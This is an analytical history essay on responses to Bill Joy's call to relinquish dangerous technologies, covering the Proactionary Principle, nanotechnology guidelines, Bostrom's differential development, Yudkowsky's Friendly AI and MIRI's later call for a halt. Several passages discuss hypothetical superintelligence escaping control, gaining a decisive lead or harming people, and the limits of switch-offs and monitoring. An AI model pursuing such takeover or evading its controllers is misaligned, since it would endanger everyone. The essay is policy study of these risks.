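Survival can be inadequate as a goal and still be necessary, because everything else More valued requires somebody to be alive. More never says how large a risk of extinction he would accept for the sake of progress. The question is especially hard for a libertarian because a mountaineer may choose to risk her own life, but a runaway AI would also kill people who had not agreed to the risk. Joy's proposed halt has a similar fault, since it could deny a treatment to sick people who would gladly take the risk.

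More's one remedy for human malice was for people to use the new technologies to understand their emotions and "debug human nature", so that greater power would not corrupt them. This might help people who want to be better, but someone like the vengeful biologist in *The White Plague* would probably not choose to do it.

### The Proactionary Principle

After Joy's essay, the Extropians worried that they were losing the public argument. Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice president, complained in *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again* that Kurzweil and Moravec were increasingly preaching to the converted, while Joy reached a much wider audience. In June 2001, a Progress Action Coalition launched at the institute's conference in San Jose to oppose groups that wanted to block new technologies (Angelica 2001, *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites*).

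In February 2004 Extropy Institute held an online meeting, the Vital Progress Summit. According to the institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), the summit targeted *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President Bush's bioethics council, and the precautionary principle, on which the ETC Group had based its call for a moratorium. Kurzweil, Bailey and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute were among the main participants. Max More turned the discussion into a rival rule, the Proactionary Principle, which Fight Aging! was promoting by May in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004).

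The rule More sets out in *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology must prove the case using the available science, not popular fears. They must count the benefits people would lose and treat natural risks as seriously as technological ones. They should consider a restriction only when the harm is reasonably likely and severe, and then keep it in proportion. A later version with the same title adds that decision makers should set a trigger for reviewing their decision once conditions may have changed.

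More objected mainly that supporters of the precautionary principle look only at the harm a technology might do, and ignore the harm of going without it. Chlorine may hurt wildlife, but it also makes water safe to drink. This is a good point, and people can die when regulators ignore it. But More said that every version of the principle was inadequate, including the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and asks only for cost-effective measures. His claim that the principle would have prevented electricity and X-rays applies only to a much stricter version, which forbids anything not yet proved harmless.

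He also accused activists of unfairly shifting the burden of proof, and then shifted it onto them. Whoever has the burden of proof will lose the argument when hardly anyone has done the experiments, as was the case with carbon nanotubes in 2003.

Extinction is the hardest case for More's principle. The principle ranks proven and immediate threats above hypothetical and distant ones, which would have put superintelligence near the bottom of the list in 2004. But it also gives priority to human life and to irreversible harm, which would have put superintelligence near the top. More preferred to let people act, learn from the results and repair any damage, and he praised the common law for making people pay for the injuries they cause. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn, repair the damage or pay compensation.

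The sociologist Steve Fuller carried proactionary thinking further in an essay for IEET, a transhumanist think tank. He complained that Bostrom "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity", and thought that a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. The survivors could then learn from it, though few people would knowingly accept so many deaths.

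### The argument about AI today

More applied the same reasoning to the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which McKibben supported. According to *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023), More called it "a terrible idea". He expected China and Russia to ignore it and medical research to suffer. He also thought the danger from a single superintelligent AI was greatly exaggerated, because there would probably be many AIs with competing goals. (AIs competing with one another could still harm the people caught between them.) More nevertheless opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, and preferred special-purpose programs to general ones.

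In a 2025 *Extropic Thoughts* post listed on Reletter, he argued that the fear before the Trinity test that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere is a poor analogy for AI. The physicists were dealing with a small system and a risk they could calculate, he said, while AI is spread around the world and inherently uncertain. This criticism is fair, but a risk that nobody can calculate may still be large.

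Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, debating Yudkowsky in January 2026, was still arguing that advanced AI could save everyone alive from death by ageing. The best-funded advocates of rapid AI development are now investors such as the venture capital firm a16z, which has published an essay promising everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI laws.

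## Selective limits and regulation in place of a halt

Max More accepted fine-grained relinquishment as one precaution among several, but for Kurzweil it was the main answer to Joy. Kurzweil (2000) set it out that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed with Joy about the dangers, some of which he had brought to Joy's attention. In public debates, he wrote, he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He believed these sceptics assumed that progress would continue at its present speed, whereas he estimated that it was accelerating and that the twenty-first century would bring as much change as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. But he thought Joy was wrong to want to halt broad fields of research.

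### Three levels of relinquishment

Kurzweil thought the main question was how much to give up, and he described his disagreement with Joy as one about the "granularity of relinquishment". Kaczynski wanted people to renounce technology altogether. A less sweeping policy would abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil favoured the narrowest policy, which would give up only particular designs or practices.

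Kurzweil briefly dismissed Kaczynski's position as neither desirable nor feasible. He thought few people in 2000 would want to return to the short, disease-filled lives most people had led two centuries earlier. He argued at greater length against abandoning whole fields. Nanotechnology, he argued, results from every industry continuing to make things smaller. Many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes, so there was no central programme to close. He then quoted "one observer" on how the parts of technology depend on one another, and revealed only afterwards that the observer was Kaczynski. He had startled Joy by doing the same in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil took Kaczynski's argument for abolishing the whole system and used it to conclude that nearly all of it must stay.

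This argument is also a problem for Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, which can't work if nobody can separate the good parts of technology from the bad. He needs the good and the bad to be inseparable across a whole field but separable in individual designs. That is plausible for a nanomachine that stores its own blueprint, since an engineer can leave the blueprint out and still have a useful machine. It is less plausible for a method such as making DNA to order, which a laboratory might use to make either a vaccine or a pathogen.

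Kurzweil said that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is true of a country that stops alone while its rivals continue. If all countries stopped together, they would lose the benefits but none would fall behind, so the argument is mostly about how hard it would be to get an agreement.

His last objection was that a ban would drive research underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Soviet Union did expand its germ weapons programme in secret after the 1972 treaty, but it had a state's money and laboratories. A terrorist group would have to do advanced research without universities, ordinary suppliers or new publications.

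Kurzweil's disagreement with Joy was narrower than it looked. Joy had never asked for an end to all genetic engineering, and Kurzweil reported that they both thought technology should progress. Kurzweil's policy would also have involved the loss of privacy that Joy expected from inspections. He wanted ethical guidelines, regulators, technological "immune" systems modelled on antivirus software, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. His examples of surveillance were the monitoring of telephone calls and email, whereas Joy would have monitored laboratories.

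### The Foresight Guidelines

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment was a set of rules from the Foresight Institute. About a dozen people, including Drexler, Merkle and Christine Peterson, began drafting them over a weekend in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay (Jacobstein 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*).

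The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Merkle wrote with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, lists several ways to ensure this. Designers could make a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or program it to stop working on a certain date. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would garble all of it.

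The encryption rule is meant to prevent evolution. When a bacterium makes a small mistake in copying its genes, the offspring usually survives and very occasionally does better than its parent, and natural selection preserves the improvement. If one wrong digit in an encrypted blueprint scrambles the whole blueprint, there are no slightly different offspring for natural selection to act on.

Joy helped revise the rules only weeks after calling for relinquishment, though they were much narrower than what he had proposed. The institute invited him to a workshop session in May 2000, and according to Jacobstein he made several constructive suggestions, including that developers should have to carry insurance. This would partly address his own worry about liability. No insurer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, but premiums could make a risky design more expensive before anyone got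 hurt.

In June 2000 Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines. It employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to write them, so its support was weak evidence that other companies would accept them. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules "a bit too cautious". The Guidelines had more success in Washington, where Peterson and Kurzweil advised on the nanotechnology bill of 2003. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, an amendment on the study of safe nanotechnology used wording from the Guidelines.

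In 2004 Neil Jacobstein rewrote the rules as scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, with nobody checking the scores. The new version, published by the Foresight Institute, also included Drexler and Phoenix's argument that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A factory could use small specialised tools instead, and a tool removed from the factory would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb.

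That change made the central rule much easier to obey, because a manufacturer who gave up replicators would lose nothing useful. But the rule has never been tested in practice, since nobody has built an assembler. Even so, Jacobstein admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it difficult to get the Guidelines accepted.

### Replicators without instructions

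Kurzweil also wanted to ban physical replicators that contain their own codes for replication. Merkle had worked out an alternative in 1992, the broadcast architecture, which separated the part that builds from the part that stores the plans. Most earlier designs for self-replicating machines, including Drexler's assembler of 1986, carried a complete set of plans on board, as living things do.

In his design, a single large computer stores the plans, works out every movement needed to make a product, and broadcasts the instructions one at a time, for instance as pressure waves in the liquid around the constructors. Each tiny constructor picks up the signal with a sensor, carries out one simple instruction, such as moving its arm a nanometre to the left, and waits for the next. Vast numbers of constructors can follow the same broadcast at once. They build copies of themselves if the instructions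 describe another constructor, and they stop if the computer stops broadcasting.

Merkle's first version kept a small computer in each constructor, with enough memory to store its part of the broadcast until the next repetition. By the end of 1992 he had removed even the computer. He called the resulting machines "gutless wonders", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

Ribosomes already work much like this. Up to ten million of them in one cell follow instructions sent from its nucleus. But a whole cell carries its own plans, so a bacterium can escape from a laboratory and multiply. A constructor of Merkle's type could also escape, but it would do nothing without instructions from the central computer. It would contain no blueprint that could mutate, and a thief would need the computer as well. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" for this reason, and add in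 *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the safety is clearest when the computer is large and under direct human control.

This is a good defence against accidents but a much weaker one against malice, because whoever controls the central computer controls all the constructors, and a hostile engineer could put the memory back. It also offers no protection against natural or engineered germs, which carry their own instructions. Kurzweil acknowledged that the design is impossible in ordinary biology, and suggested that nanotechnology might eventually replace the DNA in living things with codes from a secure server. That prospect was very distant, and he and Joy both expected the biological danger to come first.

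### An equivalent for AI

Kurzweil listed robots smarter than people among the dangers, and asked who could be sure they would stay friendly. Yet every specific design limit in his essay concerned physical replicators. A fairly simple software counterpart to the Foresight rule would forbid programs that can copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission. Many countries already punish people who release such programs. But an AI could do harm without copying itself, and the rule would not prevent the gradual dependence on machines that Kaczynski described.

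The broadcast architecture is harder to apply to AI. A company can keep a powerful AI on its own servers and send customers only the answers, so that customers can't copy the program and the company can switch it off. This protects against misuse by customers, provided nobody steals or publishes the program, but it doesn't protect in the same way against the AI itself. Merkle made the constructors safe by moving all their computation to an ordinary computer that follows its operators' instructions. In the AI version, a superintelligence would take the place of that central computer, and the superintelligence is what people fear.

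Hughes considered building the rules into the machine's mind, as Isaac Asimov imagined in his Three Laws of Robotics. He expected this to be about as successful as "moral education is for human beings", because a mind that can learn can also change. He still hoped designers could include failsafes in case a machine began to pursue its own purposes.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a limit, that the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not be published. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the American government had put its genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) protested in *A recipe for destruction*, published in the New York Times on 17 October. In an extract posted that day by Boing Boing (2005), they called publication "extremely foolish" and the genome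 "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They thought that making the virus from its sequence would be difficult but far from impossible, and would take no rare materials, which made it a real example of Joy's "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

They did not ask scientists to stop studying the virus. In a passage that circulated on the Politech mailing list, they suggested that researchers could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped make the virus so deadly, without the complete recipe. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. In words quoted by the Foresight Institute, they also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Joy's support for this is a little surprising, because he had used the first Manhattan Project as his main warning about scientific momentum.

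Kurzweil and Joy could agree because the case was so specific. Kurzweil accepted a limit on knowledge as well as on devices, and Joy accepted that the research should continue. They still disagreed about whole fields, where it is much harder to tell which knowledge is dangerous.

Even this limit came too late, because *Science* had published the research on 7 October, ten days before the article appeared. Kurzweil separately demanded that the authorities take the sequence off the web, as reported in The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*, but by then anyone could have copied it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the American government had created in 2004, had reviewed the work before publication and supported releasing it, arguing that it would help scientists prepare for future pandemics. A selective limit therefore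 needs someone to judge each case in time, and well-informed people may disagree.

### Prohibition, secrecy or modest rules

*Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) compared three ways a government might treat nanotechnology. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who had taken part in the Monterey workshop, recommended the approach the Guidelines were based on.

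Reynolds thought prohibition would fail for four reasons. The banned activity would be hard to define, because a ban on assemblers alone would permit almost all the research leading up to them, while a wider ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. The research would be easy to hide, because laboratories often build their own microscopes for it and inspectors would have no large plant to look for. Officials would have to approve any research near the line, which would slow legitimate science. Finally, the ban would have to be perfect, because even if it stopped 99.999 percent of the research, he argued, the few remaining projects could do just as much harm, and they would belong to rogue states.

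The weakest of these points is that a ban must work perfectly to be worthwhile. This assumes that a few hidden projects would get as far as an open worldwide industry, and nearly as fast. A ban that delayed a weapon by thirty years would be worth something even if it eventually failed.

Reynolds warned that the government might instead keep nanotechnology inside secret military programmes. His precedent was atomic energy, where American law treated some ideas as classified from the moment anyone had them. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and found that its own staff could not see their invention without security clearance. Reynolds also expected secret nanotechnology to be less reliable, because fewer people could look for faults, and he worried that officials might end up controlling who received treatments for disease or old age.

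Reynolds preferred modest regulation with plenty of civilian research, and his model was the regulation of genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to put off experiments that might create deadly bacteria or viruses, and most did. Scientists then agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as experience showed that the fears were exaggerated. Many private companies followed the rules voluntarily. Reynolds called this the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century.

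His best example therefore began with a moratorium, which biologists imposed on themselves. Reynolds conceded that a halt to a specific part of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate, but said that in 2003 it would "more likely keep us in the dark than keep us safe". The biologists' halt was narrow and temporary, so it is good evidence for stopping a particular kind of experiment while people write the rules, but not for giving up a field.

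For nanotechnology he suggested licences for people who work with the riskiest devices, export controls, professional ethics and built-in safety features. He did not expect any of these to work perfectly, since people already get round controls on explosives by using fertiliser, theft or bribery. He also warned against making rules too strict. American law, for example, set such demanding standards for workplace poisons that the responsible agency had controlled only ten of them. He doubted that Joy's limits on knowledge would be lawful in the United States, because banning research to prevent people from learning something raises free-speech problems under the Constitution.

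Reynolds had little to say about AI. He doubted that intelligence has much to do with power, since the people who rule the world are not the cleverest. Differences in intelligence may have little to do with which people hold power, but humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence.

### A regulator with inspectors

Hughes thought professional ethics and national rules were not enough. He proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and monitor research, with penalties from economic sanctions to military force. His nearest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets countries generate nuclear power while checking that they are not using it to hide weapons programs.

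Hughes described a discouraging history of arms inspections. The United States and Russia never accepted inspections at any time and place under their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan to add them, citing trade secrets and the secrecy of its own defence research. (Hughes writes that the United States withdrew from the convention itself, but it only abandoned the negotiations.) Laboratories had also become so small that inspectors might not find the dangerous ones. In AI research, he thought the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant", so monitoring would have to cover the world's computer networks. That idea does now apply to the largest AI systems, which are built in enormous data centres, although a finished program can run on much less hardware.

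Hughes therefore wanted automated monitoring. Satellites could scan for the heat given off by runaway nanomachines, and the groups that fight computer viruses could also watch for programs that had begun to act on their own. His most practical example came from the Harvard biologist George Church, who wanted to control the machines that make DNA to order. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous sequences, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority.

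Church's proposal resembles the broadcast architecture because it controls the step that turns information into a living thing. It would also have made the argument about the 1918 virus less urgent, since a published genome is less dangerous if no available machine will make it. Its weakness is that a laboratory could build its own machine.

Safety features of this kind also give power to whoever controls them. Hughes pointed out that Monsanto's sterile "terminator" seeds would have been the best way to prevent engineered crops from spreading their genes. In effect, the seeds met the central Foresight rule. The ETC Group and other campaigners opposed them anyway, because farmers would have to buy new seed every year. The owner of a central computer that controlled everyone's molecular factories would have similar power over customers.

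Hughes admitted that his agencies might sound as "quixotic" as Joy's voluntary abolition, but said there was no other choice, much as Joy had said of relinquishment. Governments that refused to let inspectors check for germ weapons, which they had already promised not to make, would be reluctant to open every advanced laboratory. The one real advantage of Hughes's plan is that countries would keep the medicines and the industries, so they would have less reason to refuse or cheat.

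### People who ignore the rules

Max More had objected that reckless developers would ignore any precautions, and the supporters of selective limits largely agreed. Jacobstein wrote that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Like Reynolds, he argued that a ban would leave the technology to the few who evaded it. But his Guidelines have the same problem, because even if 9,999 out of 10,000 laboratories able to build a replicator followed them, the remaining laboratory could still build a dangerous one.

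Under the Guidelines, unlike under a complete ban, the other 9,999 would still be working and could look for rogue machines and develop defences. The rules would also prevent accidents in law-abiding laboratories, where most of the work would take place. Governments and companies could deny outsiders designs, funding and markets, as the Foresight Institute recommended. This would put the outsiders at a disadvantage as long as they were behind and needed something from the rest.

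These answers are reasonable if one breach does limited damage, but much weaker if a single replicator could destroy the biosphere before anyone responded. Jacobstein relied on an "immune system" to stop machines that got past the rules, which is similar to the shield that Joy had dismissed as unworkable or dangerous in itself. So the choice between a selective limit and a halt depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack.

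Whether a selective limit holds also depends on what people have to give up. A manufacturer can do without free-living replicators, and a scientist can usually make a point about a virus without publishing its whole genome. AI developers would have to give up more, because the abilities that could make a system dangerous, such as planning, writing software and persuading people, are also ones that customers want to buy. Each developer would therefore have a reason to break the rule or interpret it loosely. Bostrom's differential technological development relies less on restraint because it also speeds up protective work, which a careful laboratory can do without anyone else's agreement.

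## The case for building safe AI first

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone to turn the danger from AI into a subject of study, but in the early 2000s both wanted safe AI soon rather than no AI. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, took Joy's fears more seriously than most of Joy's critics did. He thanked Joy for discussions in *Existential Risks*, his 2002 paper on threats to human survival, but did not recommend relinquishment in it. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, did not recommend it either.

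Bostrom listed the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, an engineered germ fifth and accidental gray goo sixth. His example of bad programming was a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

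Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. His figure and Leslie's 30 percent, which Joy had cited, are both philosophers' judgements with no date attached. They are not fully independent, since Leslie commented on Bostrom's paper. They also measure different things, because Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as a disaster even if everybody survived it. His policy argument would hold with a much lower figure. He wrote that even a 1 percent risk would deserve very serious attention, given how much was at stake.

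### Changing the order

Bostrom thought that people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world had many independent governments and little surveillance, and the technologies Joy feared needed no rare materials or large factories, so some people would evade any ban. With replicators, a single violation could be fatal, whereas the ozone layer can recover even if a few companies keep making chemicals that damage it.

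He thought people could still influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps which came first. His policy of differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, depends on that influence. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defensive systems running before many independent groups can attack.

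The protective half of this policy doesn't require anyone else's agreement, but slowing a technology down, like halting it, requires the cooperation of the people developing it. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether research is protective. Bostrom himself described a case from Australia in which researchers tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, a project that no reviewer of research proposals would have classed as dangerous. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and then they published the work.

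Bostrom thought work that helps attackers and defenders equally was generally neutral, but an advantage when done by countries "we identify as responsible". Nearly every government considers itself responsible, so governments could use this exception to excuse an arms race.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Although superintelligence was fourth on his list of dangers, Bostrom also put it among the technologies most worth promoting. He believed that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later. A safe superintelligence could also advise people on policy and help them develop nanotechnology much faster, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicator and the first good defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, he thought, except that it would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, which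 some people might consider a better route to superintelligence than programming one.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a safe superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is 12 percentage points lower.

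But the example assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous however early it arrives. If hurrying raised its risk from 20 to 35 percent, the chance of surviving both technologies would fall to about 62 percent, and it would have been better to let nanotechnology come first. Bostrom's argument therefore supports delaying nanotechnology more clearly than it supports hurrying AI. Since nobody has built an assembler, his main reason for wanting superintelligence early is now much weaker, although a similar reason still applies to engineered diseases.

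### Force as a last resort

Bostrom did accept a limit backed by force in one extreme case. He imagined that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, that dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them, and that most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon catch up. Sooner or later somebody would release a replicator. Responsible countries would then have to restrict the uses of assemblers until they had working defences, and monitor everyone closely. They should first try to persuade countries that refused to join, but if that failed, they would have to threaten or use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody.

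He regarded deciding to press on without adequate regulation as itself an act of aggression, because it endangered everyone. He thought the coalition should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to ordinary people in the offending country, who would bear little of the blame.

This is hard to reconcile with his view that bans are too easily evaded to rely on. A coalition willing to bomb laboratories could enforce much more than the governments he had in mind when he dismissed bans. He is in effect describing a moratorium on some uses of assemblers, with a clear condition for ending it, and he never explains why countries could not agree to something similar for AI. Perhaps he saw no need, because he expected superintelligence to solve more problems than it caused.

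### Yudkowsky's answer to Joy

Yudkowsky had already argued in June 2001 for building AI before nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are. He thought AI was the only one of the dangerous technologies that engineers could give a conscience, and that a Friendly AI working on nanotechnology might build defences enthusiastically and refuse to build weapons.

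Yudkowsky first objected to the word "we" in Joy's repeated claim that "we" must relinquish these technologies. He said it assumed a unity that humanity does not have. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he argued, "we" could also end world hunger, and more easily. As a test, he asked anyone who claimed to be able to halt progress in computing to first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons.

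He did think relinquishment could work against some technologies. Opponents of human cloning would succeed if they kept it rare and expensive, even if a few laboratories carried on. But he thought a halt to AI or nanotechnology would fail if anyone succeeded even once in developing it.

His main argument concerned computing power, which was doubling every couple of years. More power makes an AI easier to build, because brute force can replace understanding, but he saw no reason why it would make the AI's friendliness easier to achieve. Every year of delay would therefore let less capable people build an AI while leaving the safety problem as hard as before. If the leading countries stopped, he expected the ability to build an AI to spread to countries that had refused to stop, then to small factions, and then to a lone hacker in a basement. Eventually, somebody might create an AI by accident.

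Max More had made a similar prediction about reckless developers but had not explained how they would manage without the careful ones. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary computer companies would do the necessary work for them.

He thought a failed attempt at relinquishment would also do harm. Like Kurzweil, he expected a ban to drive research underground and favour the reckless, and to stop researchers who cared about safety from teaching one another. He also opposed regulation, because he expected politicians to get the theory wrong and demand rules that sounded unbreakable, like Asimov's laws of robotics. He preferred to trust that the cleverest researchers would have the most advanced projects. He proposed "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want and speeding it up. He argued that each supporter does a little good immediately, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves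 nothing until it has enough political power.

Yudkowsky thought people favoured relinquishment because they could not bear to accept any risk of extinction. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list that year, he complained that Joy treated a 60 percent risk and a 20 percent risk as identical disasters. In *Creating Friendly AI* he compared accepting a 20 percent risk with following a plan that has a 5 percent chance of avoiding the danger entirely and a 95 percent chance of ending in a 90 percent risk. Frightened people may prefer the plan, although it gives humanity only a 14.5 percent chance of survival, compared with 80 percent for accepting the 20 percent risk.

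The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky offered no evidence for any of the numbers. The conclusion depends most on his illustrative figure of 20 percent for the risk that remains if careful people go ahead.

### How many people have to cooperate?

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) generalized the argument by sorting strategies according to how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector or small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as the voters in a country or the countries in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money.

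Halting a technology generally requires everyone's cooperation, so he put it in the weakest class of strategy and called it impossible. Slowing one down requires only a majority, which he thought was difficult but sometimes workable for people who had decades to spare and would devote their lives to it. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, the kind he usually found most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but still vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

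One group could save everyone only if the first superintelligence gained a decisive lead. Yudkowsky compared this with human evolution, in which our ancestors had only a small advantage over those of the chimpanzees, but we ended up with all the technology. If the first AI to cross some threshold of self-improvement became powerful enough to prevent hostile rivals from doing harm, its builders would have to succeed only once, but they would have to do so on the first attempt and before anyone less careful finished.

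He admitted that the world might not work like this. If any hostile AI could destroy humanity and no friendly one could prevent it, every builder would have to succeed, for ever, and somebody would eventually fail. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

Yudkowsky's classes depend on facts about the technology that can change. A halt requires unanimity only if a small group can build the dangerous machine on its own. If building it takes an enormous data centre full of chips that only a few companies can make, a lone hacker cannot do it, and a halt needs the cooperation of far fewer parties.

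The local strategy also raises a moral problem that Yudkowsky passed over in this comparison. A group that built a Friendly AI without anyone else's cooperation would also be acting without their consent. In 2001 he had expected a successful Friendly AI to become something like an operating system for the solar system, intervening whenever one being tried to abuse another.

### Could careful builders finish first?

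Building safe AI first works only if safety can be achieved before others build something unsafe. Yudkowsky was optimistic about this in 2001. He expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming time needed to make it intelligent, so safety work would delay a project only slightly.

He made that forecast on the condition that developers would design a working program. With enough computing power, they could instead let something like evolution find one, and he thought friendliness would then be harder and take up most of the programmers' effort. He thought humanity might then survive if ten leading projects were competing, but not if there were a hundred. Modern developers don't use evolution in his sense, but they do rely on vast computing power to train systems whose inner workings nobody designed, which is much closer to the case he feared than to the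 one he was planning for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute didn't solve the safety problem in time. In 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile companies were spending billions of dollars on AI, so a small charity had no realistic hope of being first. The most advanced projects were also the best funded, and the people running them were not necessarily those who understood safety best.

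The first builder may not be a careful one, for a statistical reason. Suppose that twenty groups could each build a dangerous AI, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its design is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The group that moves first is likely to be the most overconfident. Bostrom and two colleagues later named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It weakens the case for Yudkowsky's trust in the leading researchers, whose lead may be a sign that they underestimate the danger.

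### Did the safety work speed up the danger?

Yudkowsky also assumed that a campaign for safe AI would not bring unsafe AI closer, an assumption that has since been questioned. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these discussions, criticised the original plan and argued for slowing AI down to buy time. Commenters on the post discussed the founding of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. One account traces Shane Legg's interest in general AI to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded the company in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI.

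A sceptical commenter replied to Dai that giving talks and introducing people to investors may have sped up AI development, but that the institute could have tried to build a Friendly AI without doing either. The commenter also doubted that DeepMind's founders had started the company because they expected the institute to succeed. That seems right, and it makes the attempt to build Friendly AI look less harmful than the publicity. But selective support depended partly on publicity, because Yudkowsky wanted to persuade other AI projects to adopt his ideas, and telling people that a machine could transform the world will probably make some of them want to build it.

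Technical safety work can also be protective in Bostrom's sense and still speed up the development of the AI it is meant to protect against. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI risk, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. The method was meant to help AI do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Defenders of the work reply that companies would soon have found something similar. They may be right, in which case the work sped up AI development by months rather than years.

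### The institute changes its mind

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI (2025) dates its main period of technical research from 2000 to about 2022, after which it turned to warning the public. In 2023 it set out to get the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Unlike Joy, MIRI named conditions for ending the halt, which makes its proposal a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. People would first need to understand AI smarter than humans drastically better, and have a way to keep it out of the hands of malicious or careless users.

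MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. The staff had become increasingly pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want) in time. They had also become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. On this view, Yudkowsky's original comparison had underestimated both the difficulty of building AI safely and the chance of an agreement to stop.

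In an online discussion in November 2021, Yudkowsky said his pessimism was due mostly to technical problems rather than a failure to cooperate. He added that even a handful of major governments could not prevent others from building advanced AI a little later unless they were willing to risk nuclear war. In March 2023, he called in Time magazine for a worldwide shutdown and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Bostrom had taken the same position on assemblers in 2002.

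The old arithmetic supports the new policy once one number changes. In his 2001 example, going ahead carefully meant a 20 percent risk, so attempting a halt looked foolish. If the risk is instead 90 percent, going ahead carefully gives humanity only a 10 percent chance of survival. Attempting a halt gives 14.5 percent, even with just a one in twenty chance of working. So losing faith in safe building can justify the change in policy almost by itself, without much hope of a treaty.

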